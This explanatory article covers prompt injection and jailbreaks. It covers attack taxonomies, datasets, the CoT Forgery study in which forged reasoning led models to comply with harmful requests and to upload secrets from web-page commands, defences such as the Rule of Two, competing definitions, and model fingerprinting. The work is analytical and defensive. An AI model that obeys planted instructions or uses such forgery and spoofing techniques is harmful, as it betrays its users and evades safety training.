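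| Output coercion | The form of the response | A model tends to continue an answer once it has begun | Demand a reply that consists only of the hotel's name |

An attack can use several classes at once, so the labels apply to pieces of text within it. A false claim of authority is structural spoofing if the attacker uses a fake system tag, and social engineering if the attacker uses ordinary prose.

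Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic. They write that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged, and that they would add a class if attackers were found to exploit some other part of the text. The six decisions describe how a model behaves, and no one has located them as steps inside a model.

### What 444,498 attack texts show

To compare the classes with real data, the pair combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack texts and labelled 8,663 of them. Of the labelled texts, 4,663 were curated templates (reusable attack texts with the specific request removed) from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attacks to its defences.

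A language model labelled the texts and had to quote the words that justified each label. One of the two researchers also labelled 300 texts without seeing the model's answers, and agreement between the two sets of class labels was 0.97 out of 1. This is good evidence that the model applied the definitions as their creator intended, but it doesn't show whether an outsider would apply them the same way.

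About 77% of the curated templates used only one or two classes, and none used more than five. The 77% figure depends heavily on one benchmark, ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the templates and used almost only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. Without ASB, the share would be about 60%, based on the published numbers.

The competition entries were built quite differently, as the percentages of texts using each class show:

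| Class | Curated templates | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

People facing live defences relied far more than the benchmarks do on faking the source of their text and disguising its content. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since every competitor attacked an email assistant, whereas the benchmarks cover many applications. Even so, the gap is a problem for developers who test their defences only on standard benchmarks. Four benchmarks that researchers often use for agents each cover only two to four of the six classes, and none contains scenario framing. A good score on one of them is little evidence that a defence can stop attacks from the classes that benchmark leaves out.

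Real incidents also tend to combine only a few classes. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 that became public between 2024 and 2026, and none involved more than three. EchoLeak used two, an instruction worded for a human reader and a claim that compliance rules required secrecy. Through a flaw in GitHub Copilot, attackers could run their own code by putting a plain instruction in a source-code comment. In many of these cases, the clever part was the delivery, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out of its classes. EchoLeak, for example, used an image to carry data out.

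Most injection attempts fail, but an attacker can send another email with almost no effort. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition, the SaTML CTF, achieved their objective. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and the 2% pools different tasks and defences.

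### Why a model mistakes data for an instruction

Three quarters of the competition sample used structural spoofing, which makes text look as if it came from somewhere else. Ye and colleagues, who found with a classifier that a passage's style outweighed its role tag, also tested whether this confusion about the text's source causes attacks to succeed.

Their main experiment used an attack called CoT Forgery. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For each of 313 harmful requests, a second language model wrote fake reasoning in the target model's usual style, ending with the conclusion that the target should comply. The researchers then sent the request and the fake reasoning together as an ordinary user message.

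They attacked six OpenAI models, which had complied with at most 4% of such requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. The forged reasoning worked more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open-weight models, and 17% to 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.

The attack's success seemed to depend more on the wording of the fake reasoning than on how persuasive its arguments were. When the team replaced the arguments with absurd ones, such as a rule that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible arguments. When they kept the arguments but changed the wording so that it no longer resembled the target's own reasoning, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

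The models' internal activity changed in the same direction. The classifier gave the forged text an average 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning. After the rewrite, the average for the forged text fell to 29%.

These tests are strong evidence that the attack works because of its style. Rewriting could have changed something else that matters, but persuasion is an unlikely explanation because the arguments are absurd. However, the drop from 61% to 10% concerns harmful requests in user messages. The researchers call this prompt injection, but under the definitions used here it is a jailbreak because it targets safety training.

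They also tested more typical injections on an agent that was asked to summarise a web page and had access to a file of passwords and other secrets. A hidden command to upload the file worked 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Models that seemed to have learned to ignore injected commands were still vulnerable to the same command in a new form. This supports the team's view that current defences rely largely on recognising familiar attacks.

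The evidence about ordinary injections without forged reasoning is less direct. In four open-weight models, text written like a user's message still registered as user text, with an average probability of 76% to 88%, even when tags marked it as a tool result. The researchers also placed one fixed command inside 212 framings, and the framings that produced the most confusion stated that the text came from the user. Success rose from 2% to 70% in this experiment, as described earlier. A framing might also affect success in other ways, but more confusion still went with more success among framings that made the same claim.

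The internal measurements come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better. If they don't, adding clearer tags will give limited protection, because an attacker can imitate a style more easily than a developer can make the model rely on tags.

### How often current models fall for it

Ye's team attacked models from 2025, and providers have reported progress since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI had reported low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat and higher rates when they came indirectly, through tools and outside content.

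Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. On Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents, it performed about as well as earlier models. Resistance to indirect injection improved again in Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

The June system card reports how often coding agents fell to adaptive attacks, which are tuned against a particular target. The attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario, so the risk depends heavily on what the percentage counts. If it is the share of attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56%. If it is the share of scenarios that the attackers ever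 broke, the agent was close to immune in this test.

An earlier Anthropic system card, from February 2026, shows how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. In one setting, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, one would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th. The 78.6% rate therefore suggests that no attempt worked in some test cases, while attacks succeeded quickly in others.

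These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies' models. Developers also can't use a relative improvement like the one OpenAI reports to work out how often an attack on their own agent would succeed.

### The top-ranked risk with few recorded incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. It has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for applications built on language models since 2023, including the August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026).

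The 2026 edition was the first to check practitioners' opinions against a large body of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It weighted the practitioners' vote at three quarters and the incident data at one quarter. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

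OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because either good defences or a shortage of serious attackers would keep the number of incidents low. The count may also miss some injections, since injection is often a means to some other harm and a database may list only that harm. Both official vulnerability records for EchoLeak, for instance, describe it as information disclosure, which is the second risk on OWASP's list.

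The first-place ranking is therefore mainly a judgement by people who defend these systems about what could go wrong. Their judgement can miss things, such as misinformation, which they voted near the bottom although it ranked near the top in the incident data. It ended up seventh. The vote and the data agreed much more closely on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and which rose from sixth place to third. An injection does far more damage when the model has such powers, so this finding supports OWASP's main advice to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the harm when they do.

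### Containing the damage with the Rule of Two

Meta published a simple way to apply that advice in October 2025, called the Agents Rule of Two. Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, quotes its three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

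Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three. It read email from strangers, had access to company files, and could send data out through the images in its answers. Copilot's designers had tried to close that last route, which shows how easily a developer can overlook a way for data to get out.

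The hotel assistant also has all three if it can see customers' accounts. The travel company could limit the assistant to pages the company has vetted, remove its access to the accounts, or make customers confirm each booking. OpenAI offered users a similar choice in its Atlas browser in 2025, with a "logged out mode" in which the agent acts without the user's credentials.

The rule extends Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. He liked the extension because it also covers agents that do damage without stealing anything. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things could cause harm even without access to private data.

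Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes B very broad. Developers have to identify every system whose misuse would matter, and a mistake could undo the protection. The rule also targets only the most serious consequences. A hotel assistant that reads web pages but has no private data and can't make bookings easily satisfies the rule, yet a line planted in a web page could still make it recommend the wrong hotel.

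David C proposes a related principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool that the stranger couldn't use directly. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, since an attacker who can fool the model could also make it ignore a restriction that exists only in its prompt. He adds that the remaining risk is unacceptable in some systems, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for those.

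## Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection? The competing definitions

Limiting an agent's powers doesn't stop a customer from getting the hotel assistant to explain how to build a weapon, because the explanation is itself the harm. This is a practical reason to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. Yet OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and other researchers and standards bodies draw the line in different places. They mostly agree about how the attacks work but disagree about which feature of an attack should determine what it is called.

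### Willison's two definitions

In a post of 5 March 2024, Willison argued for keeping the two terms separate. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that concatenates untrusted text with a trusted prompt written by its developer. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Under these definitions, an attack that doesn't involve concatenation isn't prompt injection, however malicious the text. This follows from the analogy with SQL injection that gave the attack its name.

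The test concerns how an application assembles its prompt, so intent doesn't matter. In June 2024 Willison described a documentation chatbot that answered in the character of a gerbil when asked about the meaning of life. The chatbot had retrieved the release notes for one of his programs, which included an example prompt with the instruction to play a witty gerbil. He called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. The definition used here requires an attacker, so it would exclude this case.

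Willison also accepts that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Llama 2 resists harmful requests even with no system prompt, so that resistance comes from training. But when he wrote, ChatGPT's image generation relied on many restrictions in a system prompt, which an attacker could override by prompt injection. He concluded that people can sometimes use prompt injection to jailbreak a model, and jailbreak techniques to break defences against prompt injection.

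### How Schulhoff changed his mind

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the HackAPrompt competitions in attacking language models, once thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, February 2024), he explained that he had taken injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking it, usually in a chatbot, into breaking a company's terms of service. He had looked for agreed definitions while writing the HackAPrompt paper, found none, and used what he took to be the consensus.

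A conversation on X changed Schulhoff's view, according to the later version of his Learn Prompting post, *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*. Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, and Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was really prompt injection. Willison explained how he distinguished the two terms, and the researcher Kai Greshake drew a diagram of the difference. Schulhoff now defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as bypassing the model's safety mechanisms.

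His change of mind shows how easily the subset view can arise when "injection" means any kind of trick. It isn't independent support for Willison's view, since Willison helped persuade him.

The new definitions also have problems. Learn Prompting says in one place that jailbreaks don't involve any developer instructions, and in another that they don't necessarily override any. The first claim is too strong, because one of the page's examples is the DAN role-play prompt in ChatGPT, which has a system prompt. The page's example of an injection is also a mixed case. A visitor to a book recommendation site tells the model to drop its task and threaten the president, which overrides the developer's instructions and also asks for something that safety training should make the model refuse.

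### OWASP's single category

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups them the same way.

OWASP's August 2026 edition still treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection but seems to define it more narrowly. According to Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents, the new edition makes jailbreaking a subset of *direct* injection, which covers only text from the user or from someone with the user's access. Read literally, this means that someone who gets forbidden content out of a model by planting text in a web page has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak. OWASP may not have intended that, and Respan's account is a paraphrase.

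Under the 2026 definition, an injection happens when input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This is broad enough to cover the gerbil, and it could also cover a customer whose clumsy wording confuses the hotel assistant. But it fits some jailbreaks badly, because a model with no application around it has no application developer. OWASP writes for people who build applications, so it has little reason to worry about that case.

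### A method and a goal

Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey from McGill University, object to listing jailbreaks and injections side by side, because injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective, so one attack can be both. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, takes the same view and points out that an attacker can also pursue a jailbreak by poisoning a model's training data so that a particular keyword later switches off its safety behaviour.

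In practice, Li and Fung's scheme comes close to OWASP's. They treat attacks that manipulate a finished model's input as a form of prompt injection, with jailbreaking and stealing the system prompt among the possible goals. They include attacks that edit the system prompt to tell the model it is uncensored, although such an attacker has replaced the trusted instructions and has none left to override.

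The weak-to-strong jailbreak, one of the attacks Li and Fung cover, doesn't fit the label of prompt injection. It uses two small models, one safe and one deliberately made unsafe, and compares how likely each is to produce each possible next token. The attacker uses the difference to push a larger model's probabilities towards a harmful answer. Li and Fung report that it produced misaligned answers more than 99% of the time on benchmark datasets. Because the attack achieves the objective of a jailbreak without injecting any text, it supports their distinction between technique and objective, but not their decision to classify it as prompt injection.

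Damianakis and Psounis also define jailbreaks by their goal and injections by how they work, but they define injection more narrowly, as an attack that overrides an instruction from the application or its user. They conclude that the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. They say jailbreaks target the top level of the instruction ranking, which holds the model maker's hard rules and safety training, while injections violate the ranking below that level.

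Applying this rule to real data still took some judgement. The pair left out collections of harmful requests that had no system prompt or developer rules to override. They kept the TaskTracker dataset because its harmful requests were planted in data that a model was supposed to process. They also kept Agent-SafetyBench, but warned that 20 of its 24 templates were really jailbreaks aimed at safety training and that other researchers might want to drop it.

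In a March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that circumvents restrictions on a model's output. In direct prompt injection, the user's text is appended to instructions from a more trusted party, such as the developer. One attack can meet both definitions. An attack must be direct to count as a jailbreak under NIST's definition, but the "restrictions on output" it circumvents could include the developer's rules as well as the provider's.

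### Does it count if the user types it?

Some people use "prompt injection" only for text that arrives through outside data. In an October 2025 post about the Atlas browser, which Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as attackers hiding instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources" to trick the agent. He was explaining a risk to people who use a browser agent, so he may not have meant to exclude anything else. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, draws the distinction more deliberately in *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*. It links injection to how an application processes external data and jailbreaking to the model's safety training.

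This meaning is narrower than the original. In the translation example that led Willison to name the attack, and in the attacks on the recruitment company's Twitter bot, people sent the text to the application themselves.

The narrower meaning reflects a real difference, though. In a translation app, the user's passage is data, and a model that obeys an instruction inside it has mistaken data for an instruction. But a message to the hotel assistant is supposed to contain instructions. If a customer gets the assistant to ignore its booking rules, the model may have correctly identified the message as the customer's and still given it too much weight, which looks more like a failure to rank instructions than a failure to tell them from data.

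Damianakis and Psounis cover both situations by asking whether the model separated *trusted* instructions from *untrusted* input. A customer's message can be a legitimate instruction and still be less trusted than the developer's rules. Without a category like this, many attacks have no name. For example, a user who talks a chatbot into revealing its confidential system prompt hasn't used outside data or asked for anything that safety training forbids.

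### Five cases under six definitions

The table applies each definition to the same five cases:

1. A user asks a bare model, with no system prompt, to play a grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about making napalm.
2. A user gets a company's chatbot to reveal its confidential system prompt.
3. A user types text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor.
4. A web page makes an agent send an email that its user never asked for.
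5. A user asks for a summary of a document in which a stranger has hidden a request for weapon instructions, and the model provides them.

Damianakis and Psounis discuss the first three cases themselves. Most of the other entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions. The Promptfoo column is based on the assumption that "external data" excludes what the user types.

| Case | Willison | OWASP | NIST | Damianakis and Psounis | Li and Fung | Promptfoo |
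|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role-play with a bare model | Jailbreak | Both | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Both | Jailbreak |
| 2. Extracting a system prompt | Injection | Injection | Injection, arguably both | Injection | Injection | Neither |
| 3. Recommending a competitor | Injection | Injection | Injection, arguably both | Injection | Injection | Neither |
| 4. Web page sends an email | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection |
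| 5. Harmful request in a document | Both | Both in 2025, injection in 2026 | Injection | Both | Both | Both |

The definitions agree only about the web page, because it contains outside text that overrides the user's wishes, and safety training doesn't forbid sending an email.

The definitions differ most clearly on the bare model. Willison, NIST, and Damianakis and Psounis all require something trusted that the attacker's text joins or overrides, and a bare model has nothing of the kind. Neither OWASP nor Li and Fung require this, so they can treat the role-play request as an injection. This case is the main reason to reject the claim that every jailbreak is an injection. The claim is true only if "injection" includes any manipulative prompt, and then the word no longer indicates that an application mixed trusted and untrusted text.

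Cases 2 and 3 depend on whether typed text counts. They also show how loose NIST's phrase about output restrictions is. If a developer tells a bot to keep its instructions secret or never to mention competitors, those rules restrict its output, so breaking them could count as a jailbreak. Under the definitions used here it would not, because the developer set the rules rather than the provider.

OWASP has a separate entry for the material leaked in case 2. In 2026 it renamed this entry from "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and extended it to other hidden material, such as descriptions of the tools an application can use. The same incident can therefore fall under both entries, prompt injection for the method and hidden context exposure for the result. According to Respan, OWASP still advises developers never to treat a system prompt as a secret.

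In case 5, the answer can depend on who wrote the document. If the user hid the request in their own file to get it past a filter, the attack is direct under OWASP's 2026 wording, and therefore a jailbreak, because the text came from the user. Li and Fung call hidden instructions in user-uploaded files indirect injection, and they would call the attack a jailbreak no matter who wrote the file. Such overlaps are to be expected because text that an attacker plants in outside content can use the same framing as a jailbreak, as Real Python, a programming education site, points out.

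### The case for a single category

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both exploit a model's tendency to respond to how a text is written instead of what authority it has. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested is good evidence of a shared weakness, because it overcame safety training and also made agents follow commands planted in a web page.

The two kinds of attack also share techniques. Damianakis and Psounis include role-play personas, instructions not to refuse and strings of meaningless characters in their taxonomy of injections because injections use them, although all three originated in jailbreak research. A developer who tests an application against only one kind of attack may therefore overlook techniques that also work for the other.

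A single category also keeps guidance short. In 2026 OWASP added attacks hidden in images and audio to its injection entry instead of creating a new one. Respan reports that OWASP thought narrow new categories would fragment the list without any benefit. Pillar Security criticizes merging the two terms but accepts that doing so has an internal logic and simplifies the taxonomy. The merged usage may also already be established. Willison wrote that a word's meaning comes from how people use it, and that it might be too late to correct this one.

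But the shared cause explains only part of what happens, because solving either problem completely would leave much of the other in place. If a model correctly identified the source of every piece of text and never followed instructions from a web page, a user could still persuade it to explain how to make a weapon, because the request really does come from the user. Wei and colleagues described this conflict between being helpful and refusing. Nobody would need to jailbreak a model with no safety training, but a hotel's web page could still hijack it.

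### Different victims

Willison separates the terms mainly because their risks differ. In March 2024 he thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and posts the result. In theory, the worst case was a model helping someone commit a crime they couldn't otherwise have committed, but he didn't think he had heard of a real example. He considered prompt injection far more serious because it could make a personal assistant act against its owner's interests, for example by forwarding private emails to a stranger.

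His ranking of the risks is now outdated. Anthropic now rates cybersecurity jailbreaks partly by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, which would make little sense if embarrassment were the main danger. His point about victims is more convincing. The person who jailbreaks a model usually gets what they asked for, and any harm falls on someone else. But when a stranger's email hijacks an assistant, the victim is the person using the assistant.

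However, this argument separates direct from indirect attacks better than it separates jailbreaks from injections. In cases 2 and 3, the user is the attacker and the company is the victim. In case 5, a user may receive weapon instructions they never wanted. Anyone who cares mainly about protecting users therefore needs to know how the attack text reached the model, as well as whether the attack was a jailbreak or an injection.

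Willison also worries that people who dislike safety filters and want uncensored models may dismiss protection against prompt injection if they see it as more censorship. Yet someone who doesn't object to a model discussing napalm still wouldn't want their assistant to send their password reset emails to a stranger.

### Who can fix it, and how

OWASP separates jailbreaks from other injections when it discusses prevention. According to its 2025 entry, developers can reduce the risk of injection through their system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. If the travel company rents its model, it can't retrain that model to refuse weapon requests, though it can quickly change how its assistant treats hotel pages.

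The division of labour is only partial, since providers also train their models to resist injection, and an application's developer can add a classifier that blocks harmful answers. Still, some of the strongest measures address only one of the two attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe systems such as CaMeL, which controls what an agent can do and where its data can go regardless of how the model behaves. Such a system could stop a hijacked assistant from emailing a customer's records to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from showing a weapon recipe to the customer who asked for it, because that answer sends no data anywhere it shouldn't go.

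Willison warned that a product sold as a prompt injection detector might have been trained only on jailbreaks. Such a detector could block the grandmother's napalm story but allow an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because that request is malicious only in context. The owner of the figures might send the same words, so a filter can't tell the two requests apart without knowing who sent them.

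Pillar Security complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some combination. Promptfoo blames several breaches in 2025 on companies defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection in the same way. Both companies sell products in this area, so they benefit from persuading customers that existing defences are inadequate. But EchoLeak illustrates their concern. The email contained no request that a safety-trained model would refuse, so a filter trained only to recognise harmful requests would have had little to detect.

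## Fingerprinting: finding out which model is answering

A filter that looks for harmful requests would also miss many attempts at fingerprinting, because these can succeed with harmless questions and honest answers. Language models differ in their wording, what they refuse and how they handle strange input. Those differences can reveal which model is answering even when the application hides the model's name.

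Fingerprinting covers two tasks. Identification is working out which version of which model is answering behind an application. Provenance testing is checking whether one model descends from another. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes provenance testing as checking whether someone made a suspicious model by modifying the owner's model without permission or by distilling it (training a new model on its answers).

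An attacker may want to identify a model to pick an attack that suits it. Customers may want to check that they are getting the model they pay for. Many companies sell access to models they didn't build, and a dishonest one could charge for a strong model while running a cheaper one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes fingerprinting as a practical check for customers, who see only the answers.

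Developers use provenance tests to defend their ownership of models. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In one, public scrutiny based on fingerprinting led to the withdrawal of Llama3-V, which was derived from another open model without proper credit. In the other, an anonymous user posted a model named miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a company's internal model leaked from a private trial.

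### Why asking the model isn't enough

The obvious approach is to ask the model what it is. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) automated this by having one model write the questions while another scored the replies and suggested improvements. With 14 candidate models, the method identified the right one 31.6% of the time.

A model may be unable to give its own name, or it may give a false one because its system prompt tells it to or because it was trained on text that another model wrote. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4, and that only one of the models tested could give its exact version. Even a wrong answer can help tell models apart, since the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi.

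### How LLMmap identifies a model

LLMmap was the starting point for much of the later work. Its name refers to Nmap, a network tool that can identify a computer's operating system from its responses to unusual messages.

Pasquini and colleagues first looked for queries that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently. If d(a, b) measures the distance between two answers, the average d should be large between different models and small between answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings.

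The researchers collected about 50 candidate queries. Some asked about the model's maker or training data. Others invited a refusal, asked whether climate change is a pressing issue, or mixed French and Spanish in one greeting. A search program then built a set by repeatedly adding whichever query raised identification accuracy most. This method can select a query that is weak by itself but distinguishes two models that the queries already chosen cannot. Accuracy levelled off at eight queries.

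The team then simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models. Each application combined a system prompt, randomness settings and a prompting method, such as supplying retrieved documents or telling the model to reason step by step. They sent all eight queries to each application and saved the queries and answers together as a *trace*. The applications they kept for testing had system prompts and settings that never appeared in training.

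To classify a trace, LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small neural network, with about 8 million trainable parameters, then uses all the lists to pick one of the 42 models. It was right 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. Accuracy was below 90% only for Llama 3 70B, which the network tended to confuse with a version that another company had trained further.

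A second version of LLMmap isn't limited to a fixed list of models. Its network turns a trace into a signature, and the program finds the closest signature in a database. Anyone can add a model by adding its signature to the database, without retraining the network. This version was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on, and 81.2% of the time for models that were in the database but not used in training.

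### A worked example with three models

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine evidence from several answers. For each answer, they multiply each candidate model's current probability by the chance that the model would give that answer, then rescale the results to total 100%.

Suppose the travel company's competitor thinks the hotel assistant is equally likely to run on model A, B or C. The competitor has asked each model the same two questions many times, so it knows how often each model gives a particular answer. The numbers here are invented.

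| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any question | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of naming the wrong maker | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Probability after the assistant names the wrong maker | 50.0% | 42.9% | 7.1% |
| Chance of answering a French and Spanish greeting in French | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Probability after the assistant also answers in French | 20.9% | 71.6% | 7.5% |

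The first answer makes C unlikely but barely helps distinguish A from B. Model B answers in French four times as often as A, so the second answer makes B much more likely than A.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once the model is known. A hidden system prompt can also make it go wrong. For example, if the travel company has told its assistant always to answer in French, the second answer is useless as evidence. The calculation also assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, so the competitor would still be 72% confident in B if the assistant ran on a fourth model.

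LLMmap's network learns from examples which combinations of answers indicate which model, rather than applying this formula. It can still go wrong for the same reasons.

### Ordinary answers and tailored questions

An outsider can't always send a model odd questions, because some applications use a model internally and show people only what it writes in response to someone else's input. Bhardwaj and Mishra therefore trained a classifier on the answers that 14 models gave to 5,000 ordinary prompts. They tested it on 1,000 simulated applications, with questions that a normal user of each might ask.

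The classifier was right 70.8% of the time from one answer and 79.4% from ten. Their own version of LLMmap, which they had to rebuild with new system prompts, reached 74.4%. They then combined the two with a weighted average:

P(model) = α × P(model from LLMmap) + (1 − α) × P(model from ordinary answers).

The combination was right 86.5% of the time with ten answers. At the smallest setting it was right 80.5% of the time, which was still better than either method alone with ten answers. The two methods apparently make different mistakes, so one can often correct the other.

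AdaptPrint, from August 2026, makes the active questions look ordinary as well. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, argue that fixed queries are a weakness because a travel assistant may refuse to discuss anything except travel. On the hotel assistant, their method would work like this:

1. A helper model writes a travel question, such as how to choose between hotels under several constraints, and the assistant answers it.
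2. Every candidate model answers the same question.
3. Every candidate also receives the first part of the assistant's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint does this from three different points in the answer.
4. The helper writes a follow-up question based on the assistant's answer, and the assistant and all the candidates respond.

AdaptPrint scores each candidate by how closely its text matches the assistant's in meaning and in short sequences of characters or words. The continuation step relies on a pattern the team found in four open models, where each model generally gave its own earlier answers a higher probability than the other models did. Starting from the assistant's own words should also reduce the influence of its hidden system prompt.

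The team tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. It named the right model 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, which takes six messages to the target, and 56% to 66% of the time with one. In the same test, LLMmap scored 36.6% and Model Equality Testing, which compares answers statistically, scored 7.5%.

Part of AdaptPrint's lead came from the older methods having reference answers from only one general system prompt. When those methods could use references from all the other system prompts, and every method chose from only 12 candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%.

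AdaptPrint adapts only a little, since just one message in each pair depends on an earlier answer. In a longer exchange, the tester could choose every question to separate the models that remain possible. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) takes a step toward this by using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to pick queries from a pool of 50. Evolutionary search is another way to find good queries.

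### Does one model descend from another?

Provenance testing is harder because a copied model may have been trained further, merged with another model or given a new system prompt, any of which can change its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroPrint, a method that estimates a gradient, meaning how much a model's answers change when the question changes slightly.

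Their argument starts with one unit of a neural network, Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, Y is the output, and W and K are numbers learned in training. The function f compresses information, so Y reveals only part of what an observer would like to know about W. The gradient is

dY/dX = W × f′(WX + K),

where W also appears as a direct multiplier. Under simplifying assumptions, the team proved that the gradient carries at least four times as much information about W as the output does, using a standard measure called Fisher information. A full model combines a vast number of such units, so the proof is a reason to try gradients rather than a guarantee that they work.

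An outsider can't calculate this gradient from text, so ZeroPrint estimates a rough equivalent. It takes two code-completion tasks and makes four variants of each by swapping words for similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, converts the text to numbers and averages the answers. Then it fits a matrix J so that

Δy ≈ J × Δx,

where Δx is the change in the prompt and Δy is the change in the answer. The average of the matrices from the two tasks is the fingerprint, and a strong correlation between two models' fingerprints suggests that they are related.

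The team tested ZeroPrint on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 model variants. It scored 0.720, which is roughly the chance that a related pair of models looks more alike than an unrelated pair. Guessing would score 0.5. LLMmap scored 0.632, and REEF, a white-box method, scored 0.896.

At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated model pairs, ZeroPrint catches 36.6% of related ones, so an owner would miss nearly two thirds of the copies. A match would still be evidence, since it is about 37 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. But an owner who scanned 10,000 unrelated models would get about 100 false matches, so a match from a large scan would need further checks.

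*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) refined the idea. It measures each change in a model's answers against that model's average change, then compares how the two models respond to the same alteration. On LeaFBench, it beat earlier black-box methods that need no training.

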